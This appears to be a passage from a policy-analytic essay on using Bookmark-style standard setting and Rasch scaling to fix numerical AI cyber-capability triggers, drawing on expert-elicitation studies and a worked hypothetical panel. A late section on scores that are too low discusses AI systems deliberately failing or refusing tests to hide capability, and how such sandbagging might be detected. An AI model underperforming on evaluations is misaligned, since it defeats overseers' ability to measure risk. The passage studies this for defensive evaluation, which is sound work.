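A small study led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, shares several features with Bookmark. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues showed cybersecurity experts five hacking tasks in order of difficulty. For each task, the experts estimated how much an AI system able to solve it would help a criminal group. The experts didn't set a cut score, but like Bookmark judges, they had to decide what success on each task implied.

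### The hacking tasks

The tasks came from Cybench (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from four professional hacking competitions. In these competitions, teams find a weakness in a program or website and exploit it to retrieve hidden text, called the flag. Cybench measures a task's difficulty by its first solve time, the time the fastest human team took. The times run from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

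The number of tasks in Cybench varies by source. Zhang and colleagues list 40, but the online repository has 42. Anthropic reported results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on only 37 because of problems running the others.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight AI models and found that first solve time, the time the fastest team took to solve a task, separated easy tasks from hard ones well. Of the tasks that took 11 minutes or less, 73 per cent were solved by at least one model. No model solved a task above 11 minutes without guidance. Those models are now old, and later ones have solved much harder tasks.

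First solve time is less reliable for ordering neighbouring tasks, because it records one team's performance and the teams differed between competitions. Zhang and colleagues warn that a 52-minute task from one competition is hard to compare directly with tasks from another.

### What the experts estimated

In Murray and colleagues' scenario, a criminal group attacks a large American company. The group has already tricked an employee into giving it access, and now has to create and install malware. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest the group's AI system could solve, and estimated the group's chance of success. They started from a 25 per cent chance without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated for another study.

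The workshop took two hours online, with the experts in two groups. They had 15 minutes for each task:

- 7.5 minutes to read about it and make a first estimate
- 5 minutes to discuss the estimates within their group
- 2.5 minutes to make a final estimate

By comparison, the NAEP judges who used Mapmark studied their items for nine hours.

Nine of the 20 invited experts attended. The researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question, and two others left after the first hour, leaving seven experts for the first two tasks and five for the rest. The participant list includes one of the study's authors. The table gives averages calculated from the published final estimates.

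| Task | First solve time | Group A | Group B | All experts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% | 27–45% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% | 30–45% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% | 33–60% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% | 38–75% |

By the last task, members of each group agreed closely, but the groups were 34 percentage points apart. Group A thought many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so an AI system that could solve hard tasks would help them greatly. Group B thought competition tasks are tidy, isolated problems, while real malware has to work in a messy network. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about whether a task was hard and more about whether it resembled a real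 network.

Bookmark's developers would treat each group as a single observation, which gives Frog WAF an average of 55 per cent with a standard error of 17 points. With only two groups, that standard error is itself very uncertain. If everyone had been in Group B, the study would have suggested that a system able to solve Frog WAF adds only 13 points to the criminals' chance of success.

### Familiar problems

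Some experts asked whether the AI system could solve the task consistently or only once, and whether it needed several attempts. The study's question didn't specify this, and Murray and colleagues noticed that experts made different assumptions. In effect, the study had no agreed response probability. An expert who pictured a system that solves Frog WAF every time was judging a more capable system than an expert who pictured a single lucky success.

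The experts also disputed the order of the tasks. Unbreakable took the fastest human team three times as long as Network Tools, but one expert called it more tedious than creative and gave it a lower estimate, 40 per cent instead of 45. Another worried that Unbreakable's first solve time was a misleading measure of its difficulty. The experts could record these objections because each task had its own estimate, whereas a single bookmark would have hidden them.

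A task's position in the list may also have influenced the experts' estimates. Some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new task because they knew the tasks were getting harder. This resembles the effect that Clauser and colleagues found with easy and hard booklets. Showing the tasks to different experts in different orders would have helped measure the influence of position.

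### Bookmark's question in reverse

Unlike a Bookmark judge, who starts with a standard and looks for the page that matches it, Murray and colleagues' experts started with a page and estimated what would follow if a system got that far. Their estimates describe the danger at five possible trigger positions but don't determine which one to choose.

A regulator could turn these estimates into a cut score by choosing the criminals' chance of success at which it wants stronger safeguards. If it chose 50 per cent, interpolating between the average estimates for neighbouring tasks would put the trigger at a first solve time of a little over four hours. Group A's estimates alone would put it at about three hours, and Group B's never reach 50 per cent.

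In this approach, security experts estimate what a capability would do, and a public body decides what risk is acceptable. A Bookmark judge who places a dangerous-capability trigger has to answer both questions at once, so if her mark differs from her neighbour's, readers can't tell whether the two disagree about the facts or about how cautious to be. However, the experts must estimate probabilities for events with little history, which is at least as hard as the estimation that Angoff judges do.

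Another difference is that Cybench orders its tasks by human teams' first solve times, whereas a Bookmark booklet orders items by the examinees' own results. First solve times can rank tasks that no AI system has solved, but they don't put AI systems and tasks on a common scale, so converting an AI system's results into a place in the order takes another step.

### From a score to a place in the order

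*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) includes that step in a larger project that modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often each attacked, the chance of success and the damage, then combined these estimates into an expected annual loss.

Human experts gave estimates for one of the nine scenarios, in which a ransomware group of about ten people attacks small and medium-sized companies. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, in two rounds separated by an online discussion. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range, which records much more of their uncertainty than a bookmark does. For the other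 scenarios, the researchers used a language model that played five experts with different backgrounds.

To apply the estimates to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers had to decide which Cybench tasks it could solve. Anthropic had published an overall score of 55 per cent on 37 tasks, so they reasoned as follows:

1. A score of 55 per cent on 37 tasks is about 20 tasks solved.
2. If the system would have failed the five tasks it didn't attempt, it can solve 20 of 42, or 48 per cent.
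3. It can therefore solve the easiest 48 per cent. The hardest of these is the 20th task, RPGO, which took the fastest team 45 minutes.
4. The estimates to use are those for the hardest task the experts had considered that is no harder than RPGO.

Using the original count of 40 tasks would change the 48 per cent to 50, but the number solved would still be 20.

The third step assumes that the system solved the 20 easiest tasks and failed all the others, which is Guttman's ideal pattern. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a system able to solve a 40-minute task may in practice fail some shorter ones. They needed some way to place the system because developers often publish only an overall score.

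The fourth step rounds down to the nearest available task, as Lin's convention does with a bookmark. The human experts had considered only five Cybench tasks. The closest one below RPGO was the 11th, Primary Knowledge, with a first solve time of 11 minutes, and the next one up was the 24th. A system that solved 11 tasks would therefore get the same estimates as one that solved 23. The simulated experts had considered ten tasks, including the 19th, so their estimates lost much less to rounding.

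### Do the results fit the pattern?

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results fit the pattern only roughly. Anthropic also reported its success rate in three groups of tasks.

| First solve time | Tasks in the list of 42 | Expected if it solved exactly the easiest 20 | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 21 minutes | 13 | 100% | 99% |
| 21 to 90 minutes | 15 | 47% | 50% |
| Over 90 minutes | 14 | 0% | 14% |

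The first two rows look like a good fit, but if the system solves every task in the middle group half the time, it has not mastered the 45-minute task. The last row directly contradicts the pattern. This contradiction matters most if attackers can try repeatedly.

Murray and colleagues tried two other ways of using these group results and considered the answers almost perfectly consistent. One counted only the easiest group as solved, and the other also counted the easier half of the middle group. For the human estimates, all three methods give Primary Knowledge, but this is weak confirmation because every place from 11th to 23rd gives the same result.

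Results for single tasks exist for the eight models from 2024, and they break the pattern as well. When Zhang and colleagues divided each task into guided steps, GPT-4o completed seven of the 40 tasks, one of which had a first solve time of 52 minutes. Counting seven places up the list of 42 would put GPT-4o at a task that took the fastest team 7 minutes. (Guidance makes first solve time a less reliable measure of difficulty, since the human teams had none.)

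Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* page gives further examples, scored by the share of steps completed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average of the eight models but completed only a third of the steps in Urgent, the third task in the order. On Missing Bits, the tenth task, it completed half of the steps, while the weaker Claude 3 Opus completed two-thirds. Luck probably explains part of this irregularity, and the Rasch model would predict some of it. A score can therefore show roughly how far up the list a system gets, but not which tasks near that point it can solve.

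How much this matters depends on how analysts summarise the results. Cybench's public leaderboard lists the hardest task each system has solved, so one surprising success can determine that entry by itself. The counting rule gives that success the same weight as any other.

The researchers used a third rule for BountyBench, a benchmark based on real software vulnerabilities that companies had paid rewards for. It has no human solving times, so they ordered its 47 tasks by combining four rankings made by language models. An agent built on OpenAI's o3 had found the vulnerabilities in tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, and these positions add up to 113. The researchers credited the agent with the longest run of tasks from the start of the list whose positions add up to no more than 113. This was the first 14 tasks, whose positions add up to 105.

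| Rule | Hardest task credited |
|---|---|
| Number of tasks solved | 5 |
| Sum of positions | 14 |
| Hardest task solved | 41 |

Adding positions gives extra credit for hard tasks, but position numbers aren't measurements of difficulty. Under this rule, a system that solved only task 47 would get credit for the first nine tasks. The three rules also give very different results, which suggests that the order is a poor guide to what this agent can do. It found the vulnerability in task 41 but not in tasks 1 or 2.

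The final step may also contain a mistake. For the human estimates, the researchers chose a task in a program called LibreChat. They describe this task as 13th in the order, but it is 16th in their list of the tasks shown to experts, beyond the 14 tasks credited. If the list is right, their rule should have selected the third task instead.

The simulated experts' estimates raise another doubt about the order. The simulated experts sometimes estimated that a system able to solve a harder task would help attackers less than one limited to easier tasks, which is impossible if the first system can also solve the easier tasks. Murray and colleagues suggest that the language model's judgments of difficulty may have been more accurate than the ranking, or that the model may have given too much weight to each task's relevance to the attack. The human experts' estimates rose more steadily, but the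 experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to make each estimate higher than the last.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their estimates could still help a future panel by showing where experts disagree. In the ransomware scenario, for example, experts disagreed more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chance that each step of an attack would succeed.

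### How developers use thresholds

According to Murray and colleagues, most developers' safety frameworks rely on capability triggers instead of estimating risk in this way. Murray and colleagues object that without measuring the risk itself, nobody can say how much safer the safeguards make the public or whether they are sufficient.

Developers' published test results can be hard to connect to a trigger. Murray and colleagues note in their March study that OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1, the safety report published with it, included many measurements of biological capability but didn't translate them into real-world risk. Anthropic's three groups of Cybench tasks are more informative than a single score, but a panel would still need the results for each task to build a booklet.

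Gekker, Segal and colleagues, writing for the company now called Irregular, defend thresholds based on capability in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025). They argue that a threshold should be convenient to measure, closely related to the danger, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a system has crossed it. It could be a test score, a number of vulnerabilities found from a given list, or a description such as "high-school level".

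The March study illustrates why the last requirement matters. If the trigger had been a 50 per cent chance of successful malware, Groups A and B could have agreed that a system had solved Frog WAF but would have disagreed about whether it had crossed the trigger. A capability threshold doesn't remove their disagreement about the danger, but moves it to when people choose the threshold. Gekker and colleagues think disputes are much less harmful then than when a finished system is waiting for a decision.

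In their own example, a software developer who works at a power plant or similar facility wants to attack it. One possible threshold is an AI system that can write malicious code and move through the facility's network with a high probability of avoiding standard security software. This threshold is still vague, because two evaluators could agree that the system avoids detection 60 per cent of the time and disagree about whether that is a high probability.

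### Fixing the threshold before the test

A developer that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can choose one that its system hasn't crossed. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard that would make this easier to detect. They developed it with 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and other organisations. The standard initially covers tests of chemical and biological capability.

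STREAM asks developers to state which results would indicate that a system has a dangerous capability and which would indicate that it doesn't. Developers must also report what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion, and whether they registered how they would interpret the results, publicly or with a credible third party, before testing. They may change their interpretation later if they acknowledge the change.

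McCaslin and colleagues invented examples with numerical thresholds to show what a good report would contain. In one, eight biosecurity experts hold three rounds of discussion about a biology test. They agree that a score of 45 to 65 per cent would be moderately concerning and a higher score highly concerning. This is effectively standard setting with two cut scores, though the panel is less than half the size that Bookmark's developers require. The example doesn't explain how the experts got from the test's questions to 65 per cent, the step that a Bookmark booklet is meant to organise.

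In another invented example, a system moves to a higher risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions based on several kinds of evidence, such as scoring above the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, or raising novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. A rule like this depends less on any one test, but each condition needs its own cut score, and somebody has to justify requiring three conditions instead of two.

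McCaslin and colleagues prefer to compare AI systems with human experts where possible, and suggest expert panels as one alternative. They are wary of relying on comparisons with earlier AI systems, because each new system could look only slightly more dangerous than the last while the absolute danger kept rising. A cut score fixed on a stable scale would avoid this problem.

STREAM is a reporting standard and doesn't require developers to fix their thresholds in advance. To get full credit on this point, a developer has to say whether it registered its interpretation before testing. Read literally, the standard would also give full credit to a developer that said it hadn't.

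## Could a Bookmark panel set a dangerous-capability trigger?

Nobody appears to have convened a Bookmark panel for this purpose, so the panel and its numbers here are invented. In this example, a government agency wants to know when an AI system is good enough at hacking to need stronger safeguards. Above the trigger, a developer must check who its customers are before letting them use the system for security work.

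Some developers already have triggers for hacking, but they define them in words rather than numbers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three companies' thresholds. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and Google DeepMind's threshold refers to added harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's framework of February 2026 has no hacking threshold. Our panel has to turn a phrase like "reasonably hardened" into a point on a scale.

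### Before the judges arrive

Gekker and colleagues recommend starting with the decision that the test will inform, then choosing a threat, the capability that matters most to it, and finally a threshold. Our agency has made its decision, and it chooses as the threat a criminal group that has tricked an employee into giving the group access to one office computer. The group can program but has no specialist in breaking into networks, so the capability that matters most is getting from that computer to the rest of the network.

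The agency then describes the borderline system, the one that only just warrants safeguards. This system gives the group a realistic chance of taking over a medium-sized company's network without hiring a specialist. The description contains a judgment about acceptable risk, so the agency writes it rather than the panel.

Staff collect 40 tasks that are steps in such an attack, some well below the likely trigger and some above it. They leave out puzzles that take a long time for reasons unrelated to skill. Gekker and colleagues mention cryptography challenges in which people find the method quickly but then have to wait while a computer tries every key. A hundred agents attempt each task, and staff fit the Rasch model with zero at the agents' average ability. Few agents complete the hardest tasks, so the difficulty estimates for those tasks are rough, even though their pages in the booklet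 are the ones that will matter.

| Page | Task | Difficulty (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Use a password found on one computer to reach a second | 1.5 |
| 26 | Get from an office computer to the main file server, with no monitoring | 2.0 |
| 27 | Do the same while standard security software is running | 3.2 |
| 28 | Take over every user account while that software is running | 3.7 |

The agency chooses a response probability of 50 per cent because it expects the group to get about one good attempt before the victim or the developer notices. For a model that anyone can download and practise with, 10 per cent would be easier to defend. Gekker and colleagues use 10 per cent in their example, where the threshold is code that spreads through a network and causes damage one time in ten.

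The panel has 24 judges in four groups. They include people who investigate break-ins, people companies hire to test their networks by attacking them, police officers who know how criminal groups work, and researchers who have watched AI agents fail. None works for a developer whose system might cross the trigger. ETS's *Cut Scores Primer* advises policymakers to appoint managers for the process, often outside consultants. Our agency needs managers who are also independent of the developers.

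### Three rounds

For each page, the judges ask whether a system that only just warrants the safeguards would complete the task in at least half of its attempts. The instructions specify the agent software and a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Each judge puts her bookmark on the first page where her answer is no.

In the first round, the bookmarks run from page 22 to page 33. In the second, each group discusses the pages between its first and last bookmarks, and page 27 causes the most argument. Some judges think security software stops most criminals, so a system that can't evade it isn't much help to them. Others have investigated companies that ignored the software's alerts, and think a system that can do the task on page 26 is already dangerous.

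In the third round, staff show how many existing agents would be above each group's median. Like impact data on a school panel, these counts could sway the judges, who may prefer a trigger just above the systems already on sale. The panel's final median is page 27.

### From the mark to a decision

The panel said that the borderline system has at least an even chance on page 26 and less than an even chance on page 27, so its ability is at least 2.0 and below 3.2. Lin's convention sets the cut score at the bottom of that range, and Ahn and Ahn's sets it at the top.

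Suppose the agency had instead chosen 10 per cent and the judges had still marked page 27. Every location would be 2.2 logits lower, so the range would run from −0.2 to 1.0. The table shows all four possible cut scores, assuming the agents' abilities follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of one logit. The last column is for a new system whose estimated ability is 0.9, with a standard error of 0.5.

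| Response probability | Convention | Cut score | Existing agents above it | New system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Lin | 2.0 | 2% | Below |
| 50% | Ahn and Ahn | 3.2 | Under 1% | Below |
| 10% | Lin | −0.2 | 58% | Above |
| 10% | Ahn and Ahn | 1.0 | 16% | Just below |

The new system has a 25 per cent chance of completing page 26 and a 9 per cent chance of completing page 27. It is below the trigger under RP50 whichever convention staff use, but under RP10 the result depends on the convention. Even when the estimate falls just below the RP10 cut score of 1.0, there is about a 42 per cent chance that the system's true ability is above it.

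A judge who understood the criterion perfectly would have marked a different page. With a standard of 2.6, she should accept tasks up to a difficulty of 4.8 under RP10, well past page 28. Given the adult literacy experiment, our agency can't count on judges to make this correction.

Real tasks probably wouldn't fit the Rasch model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected it for all eight of their safety benchmarks, and discrimination varied about tenfold within each one. Switching to RP10 could therefore also change the order of the pages.

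The agency also needs a rule for acting on uncertain scores, and should publish it before testing any new system. Suppose the safeguards apply unless the developer can show with 95 per cent confidence that its system is below the cut score. The upper limit for our new system is 0.9 + 1.645 × 0.5, or 1.72. That is below 2.0, so under RP50 the developer can sell the system without the extra checks. Under RP10 the upper limit is above both possible cut scores, so the safeguards apply whichever one the agency uses.

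This rule gives developers a reason to test thoroughly. Four times as much information would halve the standard error and lower the upper limit to 1.31. If the rule used the lower limit instead, a developer could stay under the trigger by testing too little.

Anterola and colleagues do propose using a lower confidence limit for their lowest trigger, which concerns the 32-step corporate network on which AISI tests agents. The trigger applies when the lower limit for the rate of complete takeovers is above zero. They chose this wording so that one lucky run wouldn't set off the trigger, but one is enough, because the exact interval they use excludes zero after any success. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower limit of about 0.25 per cent.

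### Tasks in the gap

Pages 26 and 27 are 1.2 logits apart, so the choice of convention moves the cut score by 1.2. Staff could narrow the gap by writing intermediate tasks, perhaps with security software on only some of the computers. Suppose they add three tasks with difficulties of 2.3, 2.6 and 2.9, and the judges now put their bookmark on the one at 2.6. Depending on the convention, the cut score is then 2.3 or 2.6 under RP50, and 0.1 or 0.4 under RP10. Our new system, at 0.9, exceeds the RP10 cut score under either convention. If the judges had marked page 27 instead, the RP10 cut score would be 0.7 or 1.0, and the system's result would still depend on the convention.

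Adding tasks can't make the scale more precise than the calibration allows. If each of our 100 agents tries each task once, two tasks near 2.6 whose true difficulties differ by 0.3 logits will come out in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time.

Tasks above the trigger also matter, because evaluators need them to notice that a system has passed it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the chance of missing a system beyond a threshold as e^(−R), where R is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the system's true level. If the tests have a sensitivity of 2 per logit, evaluators miss a system one logit past the trigger 14 per cent of the time. If the tests cover only half of that logit, evaluators miss it 37 per cent of the time. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current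 frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

### What the agency gains

The judges argued about things they know, security software and alerts that people ignore, and a reader can open the booklet at page 27 and see what the trigger means. It is harder to tell what most developers' triggers mean. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, found that only one of the thresholds in Anthropic's framework had a quantitative definition, and that even for that one Anthropic had not said how it would measure the result.

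One booklet can also carry several triggers. A judge could place an early bookmark where the developer must start watching for misuse, our bookmark where it must check its customers, and a late one where it must not release the system at all. Anterola and colleagues also want a series of triggers for hacking, but they would track finding weaknesses separately from writing code to exploit them, because AI systems are improving at the two at different rates. Several bookmarks on one scale therefore make sense only if the tasks need much the same skill.

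The agency's strongest practical reason to use a scale is that staff can replace tasks without calling the judges back. Suppose ten tasks leak during the first year. Staff write ten new ones and give them, with the remaining 30, to 100 newer agents. The software again puts zero at the agents' average ability. The newer agents are stronger, so the 30 old tasks come out 1.1 logits easier on average than before. Staff add 1.1 to every difficulty and ability in the new calibration. A new task that came out at 1.3 goes into the booklet at 2.4, and the trigger stays at 2.0.

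Testing programmes have done this for decades. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 11* (2026) lists linking to a calibrated pool of items among the standard designs. *IRT Equating using mirt* describes another method, in which staff keep the shared items fixed at their old difficulties while estimating the difficulties of the new items.

Linking can work with few examinees. *Maintaining Equivalent Cut Scores for Small Sample Test Forms* used data from a certification test with 4,397 examinees and 13 judges to compare linking with setting the standard again. With samples of 10 to 100 examinees, linking consistently gave cut scores with less bias and random error. AI agents are less independent of one another than human examinees are, so an agency would probably need more of them for the same accuracy.

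AI evaluators can also link tests through shared examinees. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calibrated large benchmarks in pieces and linked the pieces through the models that had answered every question. This works better with AI models than with pupils, who change between tests, because evaluators can run a downloaded model unchanged years later.

Li and colleagues also checked whether question difficulties estimated from older models hold for newer ones. They calibrated a set of school science questions on 2,998 models released before May 2024, then used those difficulties to score 322 later models. The average error in estimated ability was 0.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.08 to 0.12 when they split the models at random. The loss is modest, but the result may not carry over to tasks like breaking into a network, which are much more complex than multiple-choice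 science questions.

### Nobody can check the trigger against dangerous systems

A medical board can check its cut score by tracking how the doctors it passes perform, but our agency can't release systems above the trigger to see whether more companies lose their networks.

Education has a milder form of this problem. Clauser and colleagues note that evidence from outside a test is hard to collect, so people who defend a cut score rely heavily on the consistency of the judgments. The judgments in their own Bookmark study were inconsistent, since the difficulty of the booklet affected the cut score.

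A defender of the panel can reply that a trigger stated in words is no easier to check, and that the agency does get some evidence about whether its trigger is right. Suppose a system with an ability of 1.5 has been on public sale for a year. If investigators find that groups like ours still hire specialists, the agency has some reason to think that the trigger needn't be lower than 1.5. If they find such groups using the system to take over networks, a trigger at 2.0 is too high. The agency can therefore correct its trigger over time, but it would learn that the first one was too high only after someone had been harmed, which is a good reason to start low.

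### Hard tasks and harmful tasks

The booklet orders tasks by their difficulty for AI agents, but the agency cares about damage. Bova and colleagues assume that evaluators can order tests by how severe the danger is. They find tentative support for this in evaluators' view that more dangerous capabilities are probably harder for AI systems to achieve. But some tasks that are easy for an AI system, such as writing thousands of convincing scam emails, could do a lot of harm, and some very hard ones, such as solving a puzzle, may do none.

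Our staff dealt with this by choosing only steps in one kind of attack. A system that can do the harder steps on a single route usually takes the attacker further, so difficulty and danger mostly rise together. This approach works less well when there are several routes. Irregular points out that different combinations of capabilities can usually carry out the same threat, and that a system is dangerous if it has any one of these combinations. A system below 2.0 on network tasks might still write an email that gets the group straight into an administrator's computer. The agency would need a second test for that route, and a rule that applies the safeguards if a system crosses either trigger.

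Harm also depends on who can use the system. A model that only its developer's staff can run may need fewer safeguards at 2.5 than a downloadable one needs at 1.0. The agency could set a separate trigger for each kind of release.

### A scale that moves

Linking handles a general rise in ability, but it assumes that the surviving tasks keep their difficulties relative to one another. If someone publishes a tool that evades standard security software, the difficulty of the task on page 27 might drop from 3.2 to 1.8. That task would then be easier than the one on page 26, and the panel's bookmark would no longer separate the tasks the borderline system can do from those it can't.

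Staff can look for this by comparing each surviving task's old and new difficulties and removing any that have moved much more than the rest. This comparison can't detect a change that affects all the tasks equally. If developers train their systems on leaked solutions to the whole booklet, the surviving tasks will all look easier, and the calibration will count this as greater ability. To limit the risk, the agency should keep some tasks secret and rerun a few old models whose training ended before the leak.

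Ho and colleagues fix their scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark to zero, which is convenient for studying trends but would be fragile for a legal trigger. *BRIDGE* ties difficulty to the time people need to complete a task, which gives the numbers a meaning outside the scale. But those times will change as people use the new tool too.

Conditions outside the test also change. If most companies install better defences, a system at 2.0 becomes less useful to criminals even though its score stays the same. Linking preserves the old cut score but can't show whether it still marks the right level of danger. The agency should give the trigger an expiry date and convene a new panel before it expires, or earlier if a task near the cut score has moved on the scale.

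### Scores that are too low

Our new system scored 0.9, but it may be capable of more. It may have refused some tasks or failed them deliberately, or the evaluators may have given it poor tools or too small a token budget. Anterola and colleagues cite tests on AISI's network in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. The standard error of 0.5 doesn't account for any of these possibilities, so the upper limit of 1.72 could be too low.

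IRT offers some help in detecting deliberate failure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried a check for odd answer patterns on HarmBench, set so that it would flag 10 per cent of ordinary models. It missed most models that were overcautious on every request, but flagged at least 80 per cent of runs in which models were overcautious on only some. The overcautious models had been told to refuse more, and a system that hid its hacking ability without being told to might do so more skilfully.

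The agency can also subtract a safety margin from the cut score in advance. A margin of one logit lowers the trigger under RP50 from 2.0 to 1.0, which is below our new system's upper limit of 1.72. Nobody knows how large the margin should be, so the agency would have to defend it as a policy choice. Any trigger that depends on test results has this problem, even one stated in words rather than as a score.

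### Tasks that judges may not see

Bookmark requires judges to study the tasks closely, and some tasks would be useful to an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues address a similar problem with published reports on chemical and biological tests. They recommend leaving sensitive details out of the public version, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the report.

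A Bookmark panel could likewise meet in private, and the institute could publish the cut score with a general description of the nearby pages. This seems workable for hacking, since many suitable judges already handle such material at work. For biological weapons, few people have both the expertise and the security clearance, and finding 24 of them without ties to a developer could be impossible. Showing the judges vague summaries instead would remove the method's main advantage.

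### Other ways to set the trigger

In item-descriptor matching, the judges would decide for each task whether it requires an ability that warrants safeguards. Suppose they say no to every task through page 25, yes to page 26, no to page 27 and yes to every task after that. Under RP50, the threshold region then runs from 2.0 to 3.2, with a midpoint of 2.6.

Item-descriptor matching may suit an AI trigger better than Bookmark does, because it doesn't ask judges to imagine a borderline case. Teachers can draw on the many borderline pupils they have taught, but our judges have never seen a borderline AI system. The response probability has its full effect, as it does on a school test, so RP10 would move the midpoint to 0.4. This is arguably an advantage for a trigger, because the agency can choose the probability openly, based on what it knows about attackers, without having to guess how much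 the judges have already allowed for it.

The agency could also skip the task scale and estimate the harm directly. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks in a year (N) by the chance that each succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (h), then subtract the harm expected without AI:

added harm = N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀

Suppose that without AI there are 2,000 attacks a year, 5 per cent succeed, and each success does $1 million of harm, for a total of $100 million. Experts think that a new system would raise attacks to 3,000 and the success rate to 8 per cent, which would bring the total to $240 million and the added harm to $140 million. If the agency's limit on added harm is $100 million, the safeguards apply. If the experts had said 6 per cent, the added harm would be $80 million and the safeguards would not apply. The two groups in Murray and colleagues' workshop disagreed by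 far more than that on a similar question.

Anterola and colleagues' own calculation starts from worldwide cybercrime losses of about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They conclude that to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut the system's exposure to misuse to about 1.5 per cent of what public access would allow. If the added harm is proportional to total losses, the uncertainty in losses alone means that figure could be anywhere from 0.75 to 7.5 per cent. They describe their other inputs, such as the success rates, as their own assumptions, and they don't base their lowest trigger on the calculation.

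*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) suggests using Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of separate events so that analysts can update the overall estimate when they learn more about one of them. It also criticises developers' current hacking thresholds because they generally contain no explicit probabilities. A Bookmark trigger includes an explicit probability of completing a task, but an agency still needs an estimate of how much harm would follow.

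Direct estimates are better for comparing kinds of release and for showing which assumption matters most. A cut score is easier to apply, since evaluators can test a system and compare the result with a published number. Our agency could use both. Before adopting the trigger, it could ask a separate group to estimate the harm from a system at the panel's cut score. If that estimate were far above the agency's limit, the agency would have good reason to lower the cut score, or at least to find out which assumption the two groups disagreed about.
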